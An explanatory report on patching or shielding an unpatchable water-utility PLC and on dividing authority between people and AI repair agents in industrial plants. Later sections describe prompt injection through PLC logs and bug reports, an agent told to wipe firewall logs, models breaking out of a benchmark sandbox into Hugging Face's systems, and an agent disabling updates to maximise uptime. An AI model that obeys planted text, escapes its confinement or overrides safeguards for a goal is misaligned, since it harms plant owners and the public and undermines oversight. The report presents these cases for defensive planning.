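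For now, a hot patch makes most sense as a temporary repair on a process that can't stop until the next maintenance window, when a normal update can be installed. The station can stop for ten minutes whenever its tank is full, so a normal firmware update is the better choice there.

### Running the process by hand

A failed installation does less damage if people can run the process without the controller. In a SANS survey of 696 practitioners, 15% said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that another 34% said theirs were partially capable and 40% didn't know.

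Executives were much more confident in a separate SANS survey. All who answered expected production to continue if an attacker took over their office systems, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, cautions that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS doesn't say how many executives answered.

Water utilities look better prepared. In an undated survey of that sector, SANS found that 61% of facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually. This doesn't contradict the 15% figure, because the water survey didn't require facilities to run manually for at least 48 hours, and a pump is easier to run by hand than a chemical reactor.

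After a bad patch, an owner usually needs hours of manual operation, not days, so the 15% figure understates how many plants could survive a failed installation. The 40% who didn't know are more worrying, because operators who have never tried running a plant manually may discover a seized valve or a missing key in the first ten minutes. The plant may also depend on very few people. Zorz reports that 68% of respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk.

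Installing a patch is a good opportunity to practise running the pumps by hand. The station's technician has to put them in hand control anyway, and could run one that way for an hour. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026) recommends making operational resilience a central aim of US policy on AI security, and an exercise like this is one of the easiest ways to build that resilience.

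### Install now or wait

Suppose a plant could install a patch now or in a maintenance window six months away. All the numbers here are invented. The chance of a successful attack on the unpatched flaw is 0.5% a month, or about 3% over six months (1 − 0.995⁶). Installing the patch now has a 2% chance of stopping the process.

If both events cost the same, the plant should install now. But they rarely do, and waiting doesn't avoid the risk of a failed installation. It moves that risk to a time when the process is already stopped and a failure costs less. The comparison is therefore:

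- Installing now costs 2% of the loss from a failed installation in a running plant.
- Waiting costs 3% of the loss from an attack, plus 2% of the loss from a failed installation during the window.

Suppose a failure during the window costs a continuous plant $20,000. At the pumping station, a failed installation costs $5,000 at any time, because the tank is full and a technician is there.

| Case | Loss from an attack | Loss from a failed installation now | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of installing now |
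|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping station | $200,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | $100 |
| Continuous plant, equal losses | $600,000 | $600,000 | $18,200 | $12,000 |
| Attack only crashes the PLC; bad firmware ruins it | $200,000 | $600,000 | $6,300 | $12,000 |
| Equal losses, with a network filter | $600,000 | $600,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| With a filter, but an attack could wreck equipment | $5,000,000 | $600,000 | $30,300 | $12,000 |

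The station should install the change at once. The continuous plant should do the same if an attack and a failed installation would cause equal losses, but it should not if the attack would cause only a short stop and a failed installation would destroy a controller that is hard to replace.

A filter can let the plant wait for its maintenance window instead of patching now, although it changes neither loss. In the table, it cuts the monthly chance of attack from 0.5% to 0.1%, which adds up to about 0.6% over six months. Even that is too high if an attack would do enough damage. The six-month figure assumes that the filter works and stays in place the whole time.

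These results depend heavily on probabilities that nobody knows well. In the case where bad firmware ruins the PLC, waiting costs about half as much as installing now, but if the monthly chance of attack doubles to 1%, the two options cost almost the same. AI-assisted attacks have been rising since September, so an owner's estimate of that chance could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Better testing has a similar effect. If the bench test cuts the chance of a failed installation from 2% to 1%, installing now costs $6,000 and waiting costs $6,100. Agents that make tests cheaper could therefore lead operators to install patches sooner, even if the agents are never used in the plant itself.

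These cost calculations leave out injuries. If a failed installation could hurt someone, the plant should bring the process to a safe state before installing the change, whatever the expected cost of waiting.

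## Protecting a device that cannot be patched

Suppose the maker of this twelve-year-old PLC still diagnoses faults in it but has stopped issuing firmware for it. The utility then has no new firmware to install and has to rely on compensating measures.

Owners of newer equipment may also be unable to patch it. Security Affairs' *CISA Urges Utilities to Remove Internet-Exposed PLCs After Minnesota Attacks* describes a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 in controllers that run public water systems. Attackers were already using it, and no patch existed. Other owners have a patch but can't stop the plant for months. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* uses the term "self-established obsolescence" for a device that its owner has chosen not to update.

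### Cutting off the internet

The attack on the station's PLC starts with a web request from the internet, which the cellular router passes on. If the utility deletes the router's forwarding rule, the PLC can still send data out, but nobody outside can start a connection to it. NCSC recommends this arrangement for OT in general, along with switching on connections only when somebody needs them. The maker's engineers need access only when there is a fault, so the utility could leave their access off between support calls.

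The main remaining danger is a forgotten second connection. CISA (2026) warned in July that attackers were reaching water utilities through cellular modems that operators, vendors or integrators had installed, sometimes without documenting them. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports malicious activity against more than 100 exposed systems in the water sector that month, most often through a PLC connected directly to a cellular modem. A utility can check its phone bills for forgotten modems, but any that a vendor pays for won't appear there.

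### One gateway for remote access

If the maker's engineers need access, the utility can make them go through a gateway on a separate network. The engineer logs in to the gateway, which opens its own connection to the PLC, so the engineer's computer never connects to the PLC directly. The utility can require a second proof of identity besides the password, and it can record or end any session. NCSC says that owners must keep the gateway up to date. Updating the gateway is much easier than patching the PLC, because restarting it doesn't stop a pump.

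A gateway offers little protection against an attacker who has taken over the engineer's laptop. The gateway also has to be the only way to reach the device. For cellular connections, FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) suggests isolated setups such as a private access point, which can keep the router off the public internet.

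### Splitting up the network

The station's PLC, operator screen and router share one network, so an intruder who gets into any of them can reach the others. Segmentation divides the network to prevent this. A small firewall in front of the PLC could accept connections only from the screen and the gateway, and only for the functions each one needs. An intruder who took over the screen could still change the pump's start level, because the screen needs that function.

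Most OT network segments are not fully isolated. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) takes its figure from research by Forescout. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Non-state activity targeting Canadian operational technology* recommends segmentation but warns that it can disrupt processes, because old OT networks often have no internal divisions.

Many PLCs also have a key switch. The FBI and EPA recommend leaving it in the "run" position, which blocks unauthorised changes to the program, configuration and firmware. This is worth doing, but it wouldn't stop an overlong web request from crashing the station's PLC.

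### Filtering out the attack

A virtual patch is a filter that blocks an attack before it reaches the vulnerable device. ISACA's *Fortifying the Operational Technology Sector* describes matching traffic against signatures of known attacks and inspecting industrial protocols such as Modbus for malicious commands. At the station, the filter could read each web request and drop any whose dangerous field is longer than 255 bytes. The maker would have put the same check in the firmware, but the filter can be added without restarting the device and takes no time from its scan cycle.

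The filter has to interpret every request exactly as the PLC does, because attackers can exploit any difference. If the known attack fills the field with 2,000 copies of the letter A, a filter that looks for long runs of A would miss an attack that uses B. An attacker could also split the field across two packets of 200 bytes each. A filter that checks each packet separately would let both through, and the PLC would join them into a 400-byte field. If the connection is encrypted, the filter has to decrypt the traffic before it can read the field.

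A stricter filter permits only the few requests that the status pages use. This also stops many attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it blocks any legitimate request that someone forgot to list.

The utility must also decide what happens if the filter breaks down. The filter can either let all traffic through, which leaves the PLC unprotected, or block all traffic, which cuts off the screen. Blocking seems better at this station, since the PLC can run the pumps without the screen. It would be a bad choice in a plant where operators have to respond to the process every few minutes.

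### Turning off the service or replacing the device

Turning off a vulnerable service is usually safer than filtering it, because then even an attacker on the same network can't reach it. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, recommended disabling the web servers on these PLCs unless the plant needs them. The station's PLC has no setting for turning off its web server. The nearest substitute is to block all web traffic at the firewall, but the technicians would then lose their status pages.

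Replacing the device is the only way to remove the flaw. ISACA's *Securing Legacy OT Systems in the Modern Threat Environment* calls replacement the main expense of securing old equipment, and says that suitable modern devices may be hard to find or may not exist. The station's control program would also have to be converted for the new PLC, which would then need a full acceptance test.

NCSC treats segmentation and network controls around obsolete devices as temporary, and tells owners to set a timeline for replacing the devices. The FBI and EPA recommend a rolling 12-month forecast of which equipment will lose support, with a firm removal date for anything that has to stay longer. Without such a date, a temporary filter could easily still be in place after the people who understand it have left.

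### Checking that the protection works

| Measure | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access | From an outside connection, try every port on the router | A second modem |
| Gateway | Try a password alone, a former employee's account and a direct connection to the PLC | An attacker with a valid login |
| Segmentation | Connect a laptop to each part of the network and try to reach the PLC | A path that is open only during maintenance |
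| Filter | On the bench, send the known attack and many variants, then a week of normal traffic | Variants nobody generated, requests made once a month |
| Service turned off | Try to connect, restart the PLC and try again | The same faulty code in another service |
| Replacement | Run the full acceptance test | Undiscovered flaws in the new device |

Tests at the station should use only ordinary connection attempts, sent slowly. A malformed request would stop both pumps if the protection failed to block it.

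### Miller's case for controlling exposure

Patrick Miller, of the OT security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, argues in the firm's *AI Attacks on OT* (1 December 2026) that owners should control exposure instead of racing to patch. He starts from CISA's view that agents make attacks faster and more numerous but don't change the methods. Miller says faster patching, the usual response, has never been possible for control systems. He points out that exposure is the only one of the four factors in Directive 26-04 that the owner controls. He therefore wants owners to put control systems behind one managed perimeter and manage it "as if it's the whole job".

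Miller's evidence includes two cases and a count of exposed systems, and the first case supports his argument well. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a pro-Russian group manipulated the pressure valves of a municipal water system in October 2025, with minor effects on supply. That month, other attackers got into an airport's fuel gauges and the controls of a grain dryer. Such groups often find their targets with public scanning tools and get in through weak passwords or badly configured remote access, so new PLC firmware would do little to stop them.

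The second case, the Siemens advisory, gives him weaker support. Attackers used AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against PLCs exposed to the internet. But the agencies describe reconnaissance and preparation rather than damage, and the attackers could also exploit known flaws. The agencies recommend patching as well as taking the PLCs off the internet.

Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) found about 134,000 internet-exposed hosts running industrial control services in early 2026, up roughly 4% from 2024. About 70% were on consumer and mobile networks, where the registration data often names the phone company instead of the device's owner. A researcher who found a utility's PLC online might therefore have no way to warn the utility.

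Nobody knows how many plants this represents. Bitsight's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* reports around 170,000 exposed addresses a month for most of 2025, based on 13 industrial protocols. Flare's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* warns that one installation can account for several addresses and that published counts include honeypots, decoys that imitate real devices. Censys, Bitsight and Flare all sell services that find or monitor exposed systems. Still, neither Censys nor Bitsight found rapid growth, so this year's rise in attacks is probably due more to the attackers than to new exposure.

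The July attacks on US water utilities strengthen Miller's case. According to the FBI and EPA, some utilities lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Taking the exposed Rockwell PLCs off the internet would probably have prevented the pressure losses, whatever firmware the PLCs ran.

However, exposed devices are the easiest to attack, and attacks on them may also be the easiest to notice. An intruder who works quietly inside a poorly monitored plant may never appear in the evidence.

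### What a perimeter leaves open

A perimeter doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. Lee says that adversaries are operating in industrial environments now, though his company sells tools for finding them and so benefits from the claim. In Booz Allen's test, AI models reached the control network from its edge in about 16 minutes, which also suggests that owners need defences further in.

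The perimeter also has to let vendors and integrators through. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that owners who depend on them may not realise their own PLCs are exposed. The FBI and EPA add that third parties had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so an attack that works on one customer may work on others.

Filters at the perimeter can miss attacks that look like normal traffic. The scripts in the Siemens advisory read and write PLC memory through the ordinary Siemens protocol, so a filter that looks only for malformed requests would let them through. To block the writes, the filter would need a list of the computers allowed to send write commands. Filter signatures may also become less useful, because an attacker's agent can generate hundreds of variants of a blocked request and try each one.

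Miller is right that the utility should first close the station's internet connection. The utility can do this in an afternoon, and it protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. But securing the perimeter isn't enough. Three of the NCSC's eight principles cover limiting the damage from an intrusion, monitoring connections and planning how to isolate the plant. If new firmware did exist, the station should still install it.

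### The coalition's advice on old equipment

The OT Cyber Coalition's November 2026 report makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, drawing on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. They include protections for legacy and unpatchable systems, stronger requirements for makers to design secure products, and better funding for operators with few resources, according to The IT Nerd. Funding would probably help the station's utility most, because better-designed products help only owners who can afford them.

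The coalition represents the industry that would sell much of this protection. Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable founded it in 2022. Its advice may still be right, but a utility should be wary of any suggestion to buy a new product when deleting a router rule would be enough.

John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the recommendations are all good advice, but that plants needed them 15 or 20 years ago. He also said that owners can't isolate some old systems without serious operational problems. These owners have to rely more on monitoring and manual operation until they can replace the systems.

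These measures also need somebody to maintain them. In an earlier paper, the coalition asked for each federal agency to name an official responsible for its OT. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that only 7 of 22 agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked OT and similar devices two years after the deadline.

### Whether agents can do this more safely than patching

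An agent could probably write network rules with less risk than firmware patches. A firewall rule takes effect without restarting the PLC, and an operator can delete it in seconds. Before anyone installs the rule, the agent can apply it to a week of recorded traffic and list everything it would have blocked. It can also generate attack variants and send them through the firewall to a spare PLC. But there is little evidence on how often language models get such rules wrong in real plants.

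Deleting a bad rule doesn't undo its effects. Suppose the station sends its low-level alarm through the cellular router to an engineer's phone, and an agent blocks all traffic through the router. Later, both pumps fail to start when the tank falls to 2.5 metres. The level drops half a metre an hour, so it reaches the alarm limit of 2 metres an hour later. If the alarm gets through, the engineer has four hours to get someone to the station, which is 40 minutes away. If it's blocked, nobody may know about the problem until the taps run dry, five hours after the pumps fail.

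A firewall that blocks the wrong traffic can also cut off a controller. In a larger waterworks, a PLC at the tank might send the water level to a second PLC that runs the pumps. An agent that mistakes these messages for an attack could block them. If the second PLC keeps using the last level it received, such as 3 metres, it will never start a pump. Neither PLC reports a fault, so operators may take a while to suspect the firewall.

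The utility can catch most of these mistakes with little effort. It can run each new rule in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, for long enough to include monthly tasks. After switching the rule on, it should send a test alarm. The station can also send a routine message every few minutes, so that the office gets an alarm if the messages stop. Some firewalls restore the old rules automatically unless somebody confirms the new ones within a set time, which helps if a rule locks everyone out of the firewall.

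### An agent that restarts the process

Some automated defences do more than block traffic. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes an agent that can restart part of a running process when it detects a likely intrusion. The agent is a reinforcement learning system, not a language model. It learned by trying many sequences of actions and adjusting its choices to lower a numerical penalty.

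The researchers built a copy of a small plant in software, with two operator screens, an engineering workstation, two PLCs and two water tanks. The attacker starts in the office network and tries to tamper with the tanks. Every 30 seconds the agent receives six packet counts. One covers traffic between the parts of the network, three cover traffic between the office and each screen or workstation, and two cover traffic to and from each PLC. It then does one of the following:

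- nothing
- reset one of the two screens or the workstation
- reset one of the two tank processes
- reset everything on the supervisory and control networks

A reset reboots the equipment and gives it new passwords and a new network address.

Le and Stadler recorded 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, or about 14 days, to learn how each attack step changes the packet counts. Measuring how the counts depend on the full state of the plant would have taken about 100 million periods. They then trained the agent in a faster simulation, for 5 million periods per run.

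The best version keeps 500 guesses about how far the attacker has got. After each period, it updates them and favours those that fit the new counts. If the attacker controls the workstation in 200 of the 500 guesses, the agent estimates a 40% chance that this has happened.

The agent then weighs the danger of tampering against the disruption of a reset. The researchers' scoring deducts 10 points for each period of tampering with a tank and 3 for resetting its process, so a reset is worthwhile within one period if tampering is more than 30% likely. These penalties might suit a water tank that can wait for a restart, but in a plant where a restart ruins a day's production, the same agent would intervene far too readily.

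Le and Stadler tested the agent on the software copy against three attackers. One headed straight for the tanks, one explored first and one avoided recently reset equipment. Against all three, the best version's total cost was close to that of an agent that could see everything the attacker did, though the best version did somewhat worse than it had in the simulation. The results give total costs, so they don't show how often the agent reset a healthy process.

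The agent also had an advantage that a real defender would lack. It updates its guesses with a model of how the attacker behaves, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*. Le and Stadler did not test whether the agent works on other networks or against other types of attack. They also assume that a reset takes effect immediately and leave operational safety for future work.

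In an old plant, the agent's reset could cut operators off from the PLC. It changes the device's address and password, which is how attackers cut utilities off from their PLCs in July. The software copy passes the new address to every device that needs it, but an old operator screen might need a technician to enter it by hand, and operators couldn't monitor the PLC from that screen until then.

Le and Stadler plan to try the method on an industrial test bed and add safety constraints. A plant could use the probability estimates sooner than the automatic resets. Pogorelec suggests a display that shows operators the probability that an attacker has taken over each machine. This display doesn't require reinforcement learning.

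## Deciding what an agent may do on its own

The intrusion-response agent can reset a plant's equipment without asking anyone, and a repair agent with the right permissions could load new firmware the same way. The owner therefore has to decide, for each step, whether the agent may act alone, act only after a person approves, or only advise.

### The December 2025 guidance

CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and agencies in five other countries published the main official advice on AI in OT in December 2025. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because a model can produce a plausible but false answer. The warning concerns physical safety, so it could cover a change to the logic that protects a pump motor but would not cover a patch to the utility's billing server.

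The agencies also want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without human involvement, since a problem can grow before operators notice it. Where AI updates control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or independent sensor readings to signal when a person should step in. For example, if an agent changed the station's start level, a separate program could undo the change and call an engineer as soon as the tank fell below 2.3 metres.

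Another recommendation is to send data out of the OT network to the AI system instead of giving the AI system standing access. The station could copy its readings to a server at the office, and the agent could read them there. An attacker who took over the agent would then see the tank level but could not reach the pumps. The agent could not reach them either, so a person or a separate program would have to install its patches.

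Owners should also log the agent's actions under its own identity. If the agent used the technician's account and the start level changed overnight, the log wouldn't show which of them had changed it.

This guidance is voluntary, and the agencies say little about patching, mentioning it mainly as upkeep for the AI system itself. Their most relevant advice is to put an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing change management, which suits an agent that drafts a patch for an engineer to review. They neither describe nor forbid an agent that installs patches.

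### What later guidance adds

Zero trust is an approach to security in which nobody gets access just for being inside the network. Several rules in CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026) would suit an AI agent, though the document doesn't discuss them. Owners should grant powerful access only when somebody needs it and for a limited time. They should make a full backup immediately before and after any configuration change, and require a second proof of identity before anyone changes the firmware or logic of a critical system.

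In OT, the second proof is often physical presence. If the station's PLC accepts new firmware only after someone turns its key switch, an agent can't install any until a technician is there to turn it. This safeguard is inexpensive, and it still works if hostile text manipulates the agent, because text can't turn the switch.

CISA discourages patching outside planned windows unless the risk is unusually high, but it wants owners to patch remote-access systems and devices at the network's edge more often than the rest. For internet-facing services, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) asks boards to accept more frequent patch windows and even a bad patch. The utility could follow both agencies' advice by updating its gateway quickly and its PLC during a planned visit.

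The guidance on AI agents is stricter, although it was written for office systems. In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and organisations should rank the actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

NIST seems to expect agents to have some authority eventually. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), which is not yet final, outlines planned advice for critical infrastructure. Its examples include agents that respond to cyber incidents autonomously within tested guardrails. A September draft of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) adds advice on zero trust and on protecting system management functions, which an agent would need to use to install patches.

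### A proposed division of authority

None of these agencies ranks repair tasks one by one. The table below is a proposal, based on what a mistake could do, whether people could undo it in time, and how fast somebody has to act. It follows four rules:

- If a mistake can't reach the process, the agent may act alone.
- If a mistake could reach the process, but people could put it right before anyone gets hurt, the agent may act after approval.
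- If a mistake could injure someone, or stay hidden until an emergency, the agent may only advise.
- If waiting for approval would cost more than a mistake, people should approve the action in advance.

| Task | Likely worst result of a mistake | Can people undo it? | Speed needed | Agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the inventory | A missed device, leaked drawings | Yes, except the leak | Hours | Acts alone, on exported copies |
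| Draft a patch | Wasted testing | Yes | Hours to days | Acts alone |
| Run tests on a bench | A ruined spare PLC | Only by buying another | Hours to days | Acts alone, once a person has checked that the bench is isolated |
| Change a network rule | Lost alarms or readings | Yes, in seconds, but not the effects | Minutes during an attack | Acts alone from a pre-approved list, otherwise after approval |
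| Update an operator screen | Operators can't see the process | Usually, from a backup | Days | Acts after approval |
| Update a PLC | The process stops, or the PLC is ruined | Often, but a replacement may take weeks | Days | Acts after approval, with a technician present |
| Touch a safety system | Deaths, from a fault nobody noticed | No | Rarely urgent | Only advises |

The network rule is the one case where approval may take too long. Booz Allen's AI models needed about 16 minutes to reach the control network, while the security team in its separate simulation took 45 minutes to get a response approved. Together, those times would give an intruder about half an hour on the control network before the team could act. Blocking outside connections to the station for an hour does little harm, provided the low-level alarm can still get out. The utility can therefore test that block beforehand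 and let the agent switch it on without waiting for approval. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) similarly recommends giving human defenders authority to carry out containment actions that the organisation has already approved and tested.

The PLC's place in the table depends on the plant. At the station, a full tank gives people eight hours to recover from a bad update. At a chemical reactor, a wrong command could do harm within seconds, so an agent there should only advise. Even at the station, this row allows an agent more than the May guidance does, since few people would call updating the town's only pump controller low-risk. An owner who wants to follow the guidance strictly should have the technician load the file.

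Approval should cover one exact file, one device and one time period. An ordinary program can enforce the file restriction by calculating each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte does, and refusing to install any file whose hash differs from the approved one. Without that check, an agent could rebuild the firmware after approval, perhaps to remove a compiler warning, and install a version that nobody had tested.

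### Speed, scarce staff and approval fatigue

Attack speed, the most obvious reason to give agents more freedom, is a good argument for fast blocking but a weak one for installing patches without approval. In the earlier example of a plant with one maintenance window a year, a flaw stayed open for about 280 days. If approval added three days, skipping approval would shorten the total by about 1%.

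Staff shortages are a good reason to use agents, at least to prepare updates. A small utility may have one engineer who understands the pumps, and an agent that compares settings and collects test results could save that person hours on every update. But that engineer is also the person most likely to notice a bad patch or to run the station by hand afterwards, and CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode those manual skills.

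A system that asks for approval too often also wears people out. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts in the studies they reviewed. Many of those overrides were correct because the alerts were irrelevant, but people who see many irrelevant alerts learn to dismiss alerts without reading them. If a repair agent asked 25 questions for each of 40 stations, a manager would have to answer 1,000 questions, and the last few hundred answers would probably be of little use.

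An agent can work with fewer approvals without being given more authority over the plant. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that it had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code by confining the agent to certain files and network connections and letting it work freely within those limits. A repair agent can work the same way on an isolated test bench, which leaves the manager only a few decisions, such as whether to install the tested file.

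### Whether reviewers catch bad advice

Human approval is only useful if the reviewer notices mistakes, and experiments in other fields suggest that reviewers often miss them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

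People also miss problems that a machine fails to report. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Students whose automated aid failed to mention certain events responded correctly to only 59% of them, while students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events. The gauges were equally visible to both groups. An engineer who receives a page of passed tests could similarly stop looking at the recordings.

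Neither experiment involved patches, and an engineer can run further tests before deciding, which may help a lot, so the results give only a rough idea of what approval adds. In the earlier invented example, an automated check let through 300 wrong patches, or 3.8% of those it accepted. If a reviewer approved every right patch and caught 46% of the wrong ones, about 162 wrong patches would remain, or 2.1%. If the reviewer caught only 20%, 240 would remain, or 3.1%. Review is worth having at either rate, but it would not make a poor automated check safe.

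CISA recommends asking for explanations of AI outputs, but calls it an open question whether current methods are good enough for OT. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives reason for doubt, because it found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Making people think first seems to work better. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reduced overreliance with designs such as having people make their own decision before seeing the machine's. Participants liked these designs least, so a utility may have to require them. The station's engineer could write down which settings and readings the patch should change before opening the agent's report.

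A utility could also test its reviewers by slipping a few deliberately faulty patches into the review queue and counting how many they reject. The installer must block these patches even if a reviewer approves them, so that the test doesn't cause an outage.

### Irreversible errors and hidden knowledge

Forescout's ruined controller shows that an agent can do permanent damage while working on an authorised task. Agents can also break out of the limits set for them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes OpenAI's July evaluation, in which models were supposed to solve a cybersecurity benchmark. To get the solution, the models used an unknown flaw in other software to reach the internet, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. OpenAI had deliberately left off its usual safeguards, so the test is weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal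 use. But it does suggest that an owner shouldn't rely on an instruction such as "stay on the test bench" without a physical or network barrier.

A badly chosen goal can lead an agent to do harm even if it never breaks out of its confinement. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent that disables security updates because its task is to maximise uptime and updates need restarts. A repair agent told to reduce the number of open flaws could make the opposite mistake and switch off a flawed service that carries an alarm.

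Agents may also lack knowledge that nobody has written down. In Pulse and colleagues' test, a model without operator input often chose the wrong sensor. People can lack knowledge too, as the engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant did when he or she didn't know about a link that an agent with the network records might have found. Hidden knowledge is therefore a reason to ask someone likely to have it, and a security manager who has never visited the station is a poor choice to approve a change to its pumps.

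### Who pays for a mistake

CISA and its partners hold humans responsible for physical safety, but that doesn't settle who pays for the damage if an agent's patch floods a street. The utility, the PLC's maker, the integrator and the agent's supplier could blame one another, and there is little case law on industrial agents.

An owner probably can't blame the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. The sum was small and the decision binds no other court, but the reasoning would apply equally to a repair agent.

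Recovering losses from a supplier could take years. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over the faulty July 2024 update, claiming about $500 million in losses. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of the case proceed. Many software contracts cap what a customer can claim, often far below the cost of an outage.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A maker can be liable for injuries caused by a defective update under its control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it into service can count as its maker. An owner whose agent rewrites a PLC's firmware could therefore take on the maker's liability to injured people. The directive doesn't cover a company's own lost production.

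Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) predicts stricter compliance expectations for agents and advises organisations to keep records of how they reduced the risks. A signed approval with the test results attached would be part of such a record. It wouldn't settle who pays if something goes wrong, so the utility should agree on that with its suppliers before giving an agent access to its systems.

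### How a repair agent becomes a target

A repair agent reads text from many sources and may have permission to change equipment. An attacker who controls some of that text may be able to misuse the permission through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the text so that the model follows them as if they came from its owner. If the station's PLC logs part of each web request, anyone who can send a request can put text in the log. Attackers may also be able to hide instructions in bug reports and source code comments.

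An attacker can also misuse an agent simply by giving it instructions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an insider who tells a patching agent to install an update on every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider has no authority to give those orders.

The centre recommends filters for hostile instructions, among other defences, but owners shouldn't depend on these filters. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks, most of them more than 90% of the time. Newer models and filters may resist better, but it is safer to assume that some hostile text will get through and to limit the harm it can cause.

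One way to keep hostile text in a log from triggering a firmware update is to split the work. The agent that reads logs and reports gets no permission to change anything. It passes only fixed fields, such as the PLC's model, its firmware version and whether a flaw applies, to a separate program that installs updates. Hostile text could still make the agent report a vulnerable PLC as safe, so an engineer should check some of its answers against the evidence.

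Stolen credentials are dangerous even if nobody fools the model. If an agent can update 40 stations at any time, so can anyone who steals its credentials. If each credential works for only one station and expires after half an hour, a thief who steals one can update only that station, for at most half an hour. The system should check permission before every important action, because a check made only at start-up can go out of date. The agent should also be unable to change its own permissions or edit the logs.

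An attacker may tamper with an update before the agent receives it. A digital signature won't reveal this if the tampering happened before the maker signed the file. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in SolarWinds software, which the company then signed and distributed to as many as 18,000 customers. An agent that installed every signed update within minutes would have helped the attackers. Bench tests may miss malicious code that stays inactive during the test, so the owner should also update a few devices first and watch them for unexpected connections. This leaves the other devices exposed for longer when attackers are already using the flaw that the update fixes.

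The owner also needs protections that the agent cannot reach. The station's independent pressure switch is one of these, so it should stay off the network.

### What plants and suppliers have deployed

AI already controls some industrial equipment without a person approving each action. In 2018, Google described a system that adjusts the cooling of its data centres. A local control system checks each action against safety limits, and operators can take over at any time. In Japan, the equipment maker Yokogawa ran part of a chemical plant with a reinforcement learning system for 35 days in 2022, and the plant adopted the system for regular use in 2023. Both systems adjust a known process within fixed limits, and neither repairs software.

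Language models mostly work further from the equipment. CISA and its partners say they typically run in the business network, possibly with data exported from OT, while predictive models run closer to the process. Siemens sells an assistant that helps engineers write PLC code, and thyssenkrupp Automation Engineering announced in 2024 that it would introduce the assistant worldwide. An engineer still decides what goes into the PLC. Nozomi's assistant for finding exposed devices likewise gives advice.

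The evidence on patching industrial equipment comes from test benches. Researchers have patched running PLCs with *ICSPatch* and RLPatch, but they prepared and supervised the work themselves. In November 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition was still asking the US government to help bring AI-enabled defences into OT.

No plant or supplier has publicly documented an AI agent patching a live industrial controller unattended, so an owner considering it has no published failure rate to consult. It may have happened without being reported, since plants rarely publish their maintenance records.
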